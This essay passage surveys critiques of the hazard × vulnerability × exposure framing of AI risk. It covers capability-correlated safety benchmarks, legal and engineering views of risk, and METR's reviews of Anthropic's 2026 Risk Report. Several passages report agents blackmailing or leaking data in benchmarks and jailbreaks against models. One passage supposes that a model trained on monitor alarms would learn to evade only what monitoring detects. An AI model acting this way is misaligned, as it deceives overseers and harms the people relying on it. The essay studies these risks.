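| Attacks on language models | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5% | Human-written jailbreaks −31.4%, GCG −28.4% |
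| Calibration (against accuracy) | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5% |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Whether one is often depends more on the choice of benchmark than on its subject. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is moral, and more capable models do better. But more capable models tend to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how ruthlessly an agent behaves in text-based games, and on sycophancy tests, which measure how far a model repeats back the answer its user prefers.

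A score can mix safety with ability, as the Brier score does when it is used to measure calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though the two are equally well calibrated.

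Ren and colleagues argue that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, but Hendrycks's record is better than that suggests. The 2022 post had already advised researchers to avoid the Brier score and to work on honesty instead of truthfulness. It also noted that training on attacks written by people seemed to make text models more capable, which fits the result for ANLI, a test built from such examples. But some of that advice rested on earlier measurements, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning alone would have been enough.

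The correlations suggest another way to set priorities. If a safety property improves as models grow, developers will probably improve it without help, and safety researchers can focus on properties that stay the same or get worse. That would favour work on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge over work on common misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests. However, a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything useful. The study also omits three of the four monitoring problems in the 2022 table (transparency, anomaly detection and trojans) because they lack established benchmarks.

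Correlations can also change with the choice of models and scoring rule. Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a 71 per cent correlation with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they labelled correctly had a correlation of only 16 per cent with MMLU. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results.

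The choice of models mattered just as much. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of −44 per cent between knowledge and good behaviour. When Wang and colleagues widened the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −16 per cent, though this estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original figure. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) was 8 per cent among 21 models and 34 per cent among 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations, but with older models and different attacks. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. Li and colleagues note that several other benchmarks have found more capable agents to be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. A ranking of research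 based on such correlations therefore needs rechecking with each generation of models, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

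## Researchers who use the factors differently or doubt them

### Vulnerability as a property of society

Every problem in the 2022 ratings is one that ML researchers could work on. Other researchers use the same three factors but look for vulnerability and exposure in laws, institutions and customs. Four years before Hendrycks and Mazeika published their equation, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) set out a very similar one in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper on existential risk from the perspective of law and policy:

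Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Here a hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems, and exposure is the point of contact between the hazard and the vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards that could destroy humanity by themselves, such as a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. They accept that a few hazards are too big for the other factors to matter much. No institution could help if a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable. But a fragile civilisation could also collapse after a minor shock, or a long run of them, so they attach the word "existential" to a different factor:

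Existential risk = Hazard × Existential vulnerability × Exposure

This kind of slow collapse is the "boring apocalypse" of the title. To help people find the weaknesses that could lead to one, they sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin:

| Origin | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence itself | Dependence on food, water and air | Supervolcanoes |
| Inaction, or an indirect effect | No defence against asteroids | Extreme climate change |
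| Carelessness, or a direct effect | Centralised power grids that a solar flare could disable | Deforestation |
| Intention | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack | Nuclear weapons held for deterrence |

Law can do almost nothing about the vulnerabilities in the top row, and Liu and colleagues think it can do more about those further down. But people often have reasons for the risks they take deliberately. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe even with better flood defences.

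Liu and colleagues describe dangers from AI that a focus on the model could miss, because they don't require a model with bad goals. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden weapons on which nuclear deterrence depends. Job losses and automated propaganda might never be catastrophic themselves, but they could make the public so distrustful that governments pass rushed laws or stop cooperating on other dangers. Liu and colleagues also warn that governments might adopt a technical fix as a symbolic gesture and neglect harder reforms.

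Applying the factors to society rather than to the model does not make them easier to use, however. The paper treats superintelligence as a hazard, lists misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, and lists AI in general as an indirect exposure. The same technology can fit all three categories, so its label depends on the scenario one describes.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that systemic safety already covers society. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide AI risks into three scopes: the individual system, the organisation that operates it, and the wider society. An AI arms race is one of their examples of a societal risk. Liu and colleagues differ mainly in the remedies they propose. They want better laws and institutions, while the systemic projects in the 2022 ratings all use or improve ML. ML researchers can reasonably stick to what they know how to do, but nobody can tell from their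 ratings whether a new law would reduce risk more than any project on the list.

### Who is vulnerable to AI

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their judgements, see how the rest of the group answered, and can then revise their own answers. For each risk, the experts estimated how severe the harm might be and rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy and seven groups, such as developers, users and regulators.

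The survey defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred. The survey therefore combines Hendrycks's second and third factors into a single rating. This rating can identify who needs protection, but a bank cannot tell from a high rating alone whether to rely less on AI or to prepare better for its failures.

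The experts judged users and members of the public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They also rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI, and ranked hotels and restaurants near the bottom.

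In terms of the equation, the people exposed to the hazard are mostly not the companies that control it. The MIT team notes that this is normal in aviation and medicine, where engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for protecting the public. Those industries compensate with mandatory standards and legal liability, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. Hendrycks and Mazeika could call the mismatch a systemic hazard, since they count competition and poor incentives among the causes of accidents. But their equation gives a single figure for risk, which does not show who bears it.

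The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. These figures are averages of expert opinion, not measured frequencies. An event could count as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold, so these figures are weak evidence about existential risk.

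### Hazards that respond to defences

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, so a threat depends partly on there being something to exploit. Unlike a toxic gas, which spreads whether or not workers wear protective clothing, a burglar looks for an unlocked door. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that good defences deter attackers in computer security. If the same is true in machine learning, robustness research lowers the hazard as well as the vulnerability, although they link it only to vulnerability.

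Deterrence is a case where two factors fall together. In other cases, an improvement in one factor can cancel out an improvement in another. In the earlier example, 200 of a model's 1,000 harmful attempts got past monitoring, and half of those did $1,000 of damage each. Suppose that alignment training halves the attempts but removes only ones that monitoring would have caught anyway. The 200 attempts that got past monitoring are still there, and they now make up 40 per cent of the remaining 500:

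500 attempts × 40% × 50% × $1,000 = $100,000

If developers used the monitoring system's alarms to train the model, the model would learn to avoid only what the system detects. It could then attempt half as much harm while the company lost as much money as before.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised a similar formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). The US Department of Homeland Security used a method based on it to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is roughly the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms, that one cannot simply add up the resulting risks, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. The scores are therefore a poor guide to dividing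 a budget.

In an invented example of the budget problem, terrorists are certain to attack one of two undefended buildings, each worth $1 million and equally likely to be the target. The formula gives each building a risk of $500,000, so fortifying one seems to save $500,000. But if the terrorists notice the new defences and attack the other building, the loss is still $1 million. Cox recommended that defenders predict the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that works best given that response. Here, they would find that fortifying only one building would not reduce the loss.

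Cox was writing about terrorism, but the argument also applies when someone who wants to misuse AI can choose between several models. Making one model harder to misuse may only lead that person to use another. In that case, the expected-risk sum in the 2022 paper would show a reduction in risk that hadn't happened, because it adds up hazards one at a time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer Cox's objection, because their "×" only indicates interaction and they write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent". But these qualifications also make the equation less informative. Hendrycks's later claim in the textbook, that lowering any factor lowers the risk, is true only if the other factors don't rise in response.

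Treating the factors separately is a fair approximation for many accidents, because a hazard like an upside-down stop sign does not react to a car's training. It is much less accurate for attackers, or for a model that learns to avoid detection.

### Causes in the wider system

A system can also fail when every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes such a case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software interpreted a brief signal from the legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs normally produced that signal as they unfolded. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators.

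Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the search for a single "root cause" because real accidents involve feedback loops and many contributing causes, such as a weak safety culture, an underfunded safety team or pressure from competitors. They conclude that it is "simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly". For example, making a safety feature cheaper may lead more developers to include it and so prevent accidents, even if nobody can say which ones.

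There is still a good case for asking researchers how their work would prevent a failure, because almost any project might help indirectly, including one that mainly makes models more capable. Unless researchers state how their work would reduce risk, nobody can estimate the size of the reduction or notice an implausible step. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want some account of this kind, since their x-risk sheet includes a question about which hazards or vulnerabilities the work affects. A reasonable compromise would be to allow indirect ways of reducing risk, provided that researchers spell out the steps.

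### Assessing a particular use

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks that many AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) does not discuss Hendrycks's work, but some of its arguments apply to that work. One is that alignment is not a branch of safety. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm its surroundings. An aligned system, as Khlaaf uses the term, does what people want, and what they want may be harmful or have effects that nobody foresaw.

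Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer this objection with their later definition of alignment, which is making a model less hazardous in itself. Under that definition, a model that faithfully carries out a harmful plan is not fully aligned. The earlier wording, "steering ML systems", is more open to the objection because people can steer a system towards harm.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from security, which protects a system from its surroundings. Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues call robustness, such as defending a malware detector against attackers, would count as security under this distinction. An assessor who uses it has to state whether the model is the source of the danger or its target.

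Khlaaf's main proposal is to assess an AI system only for a stated "operational design domain", an idea from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. For AI in general, the domain would specify the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risk.

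One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that its training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. If a doctor or patient uses the program on darker skin, it may mistake a cancer for something harmless. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The gap in the data would matter less if clinics used the program only on patients like those in the training set, so exposure and vulnerability depend on the use as well as the model.

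Khlaaf admits that estimating these probabilities is an open problem. Engineers can measure how often a metal part breaks, but software fails because of its design, and developers of an ML model design only how it learns. The same difficulty affects the "nines of reliability" in the 2022 paper, since a success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### Estimates in broad bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a way to estimate such risks anyway. They cite Hendrycks among the experts who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Probabilistic risk assessment is a standard method in the nuclear industry, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers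 and cables. But a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may discover ways to fail that its designers never considered.

Wisakanto and colleagues instead trace pathways to harms in the world from a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and the tools and access that let it act. For each pathway, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and write down their assumptions.

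To find pathways, the researchers imagine one feature at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed. They then look for combinations where one feature makes another more dangerous, which partly addresses the problem of separating the factors. They also look for harms from competence as well as incompetence. For instance, a model might be good at planning but bad at foreseeing side effects, and so carry out an unsafe plan very effectively.

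Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so their risk estimates are imprecise. If each band of likelihood or severity covers a tenfold range, the product of the two could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range. A research advance that halved the likelihood would usually leave it in the same band. Such estimates could help a regulator decide whether a system is far too dangerous to release, but they could rarely show which of two safety projects had reduced the system's risk more.

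### Estimating the factors for a real system

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the factors for different purposes. Hendrycks and his co-authors sort research whose results may end up in many different systems, and they can list possible remedies without numbers. Khlaaf wants to know whether one system is safe enough for one use, and Cox wants to spend a budget well against opponents who adapt. Both purposes require estimates, and for both it matters a great deal whether the factors affect one another.

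In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to assess its own models. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are at least somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm. These claims correspond loosely to the factors. Capabilities affect the hazard's severity, misalignment affects its prevalence, and safeguards such as monitoring limit exposure.

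Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

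The reassurance therefore came mostly from one part of one factor, the severity of what the models could do. None of the four research areas had produced this reassurance, which is hard to verify and will weaken as models improve. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that tests only set a lower limit on a model's capabilities, since a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden capabilities among the limitations of its argument.

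In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a model could do ten times as much damage, the product of the other factors would have to fall to a tenth for the risk to stay the same. Those factors include how often misalignment occurs and how well monitoring works, which METR's reviewers had found hardest to judge from Anthropic's evidence.
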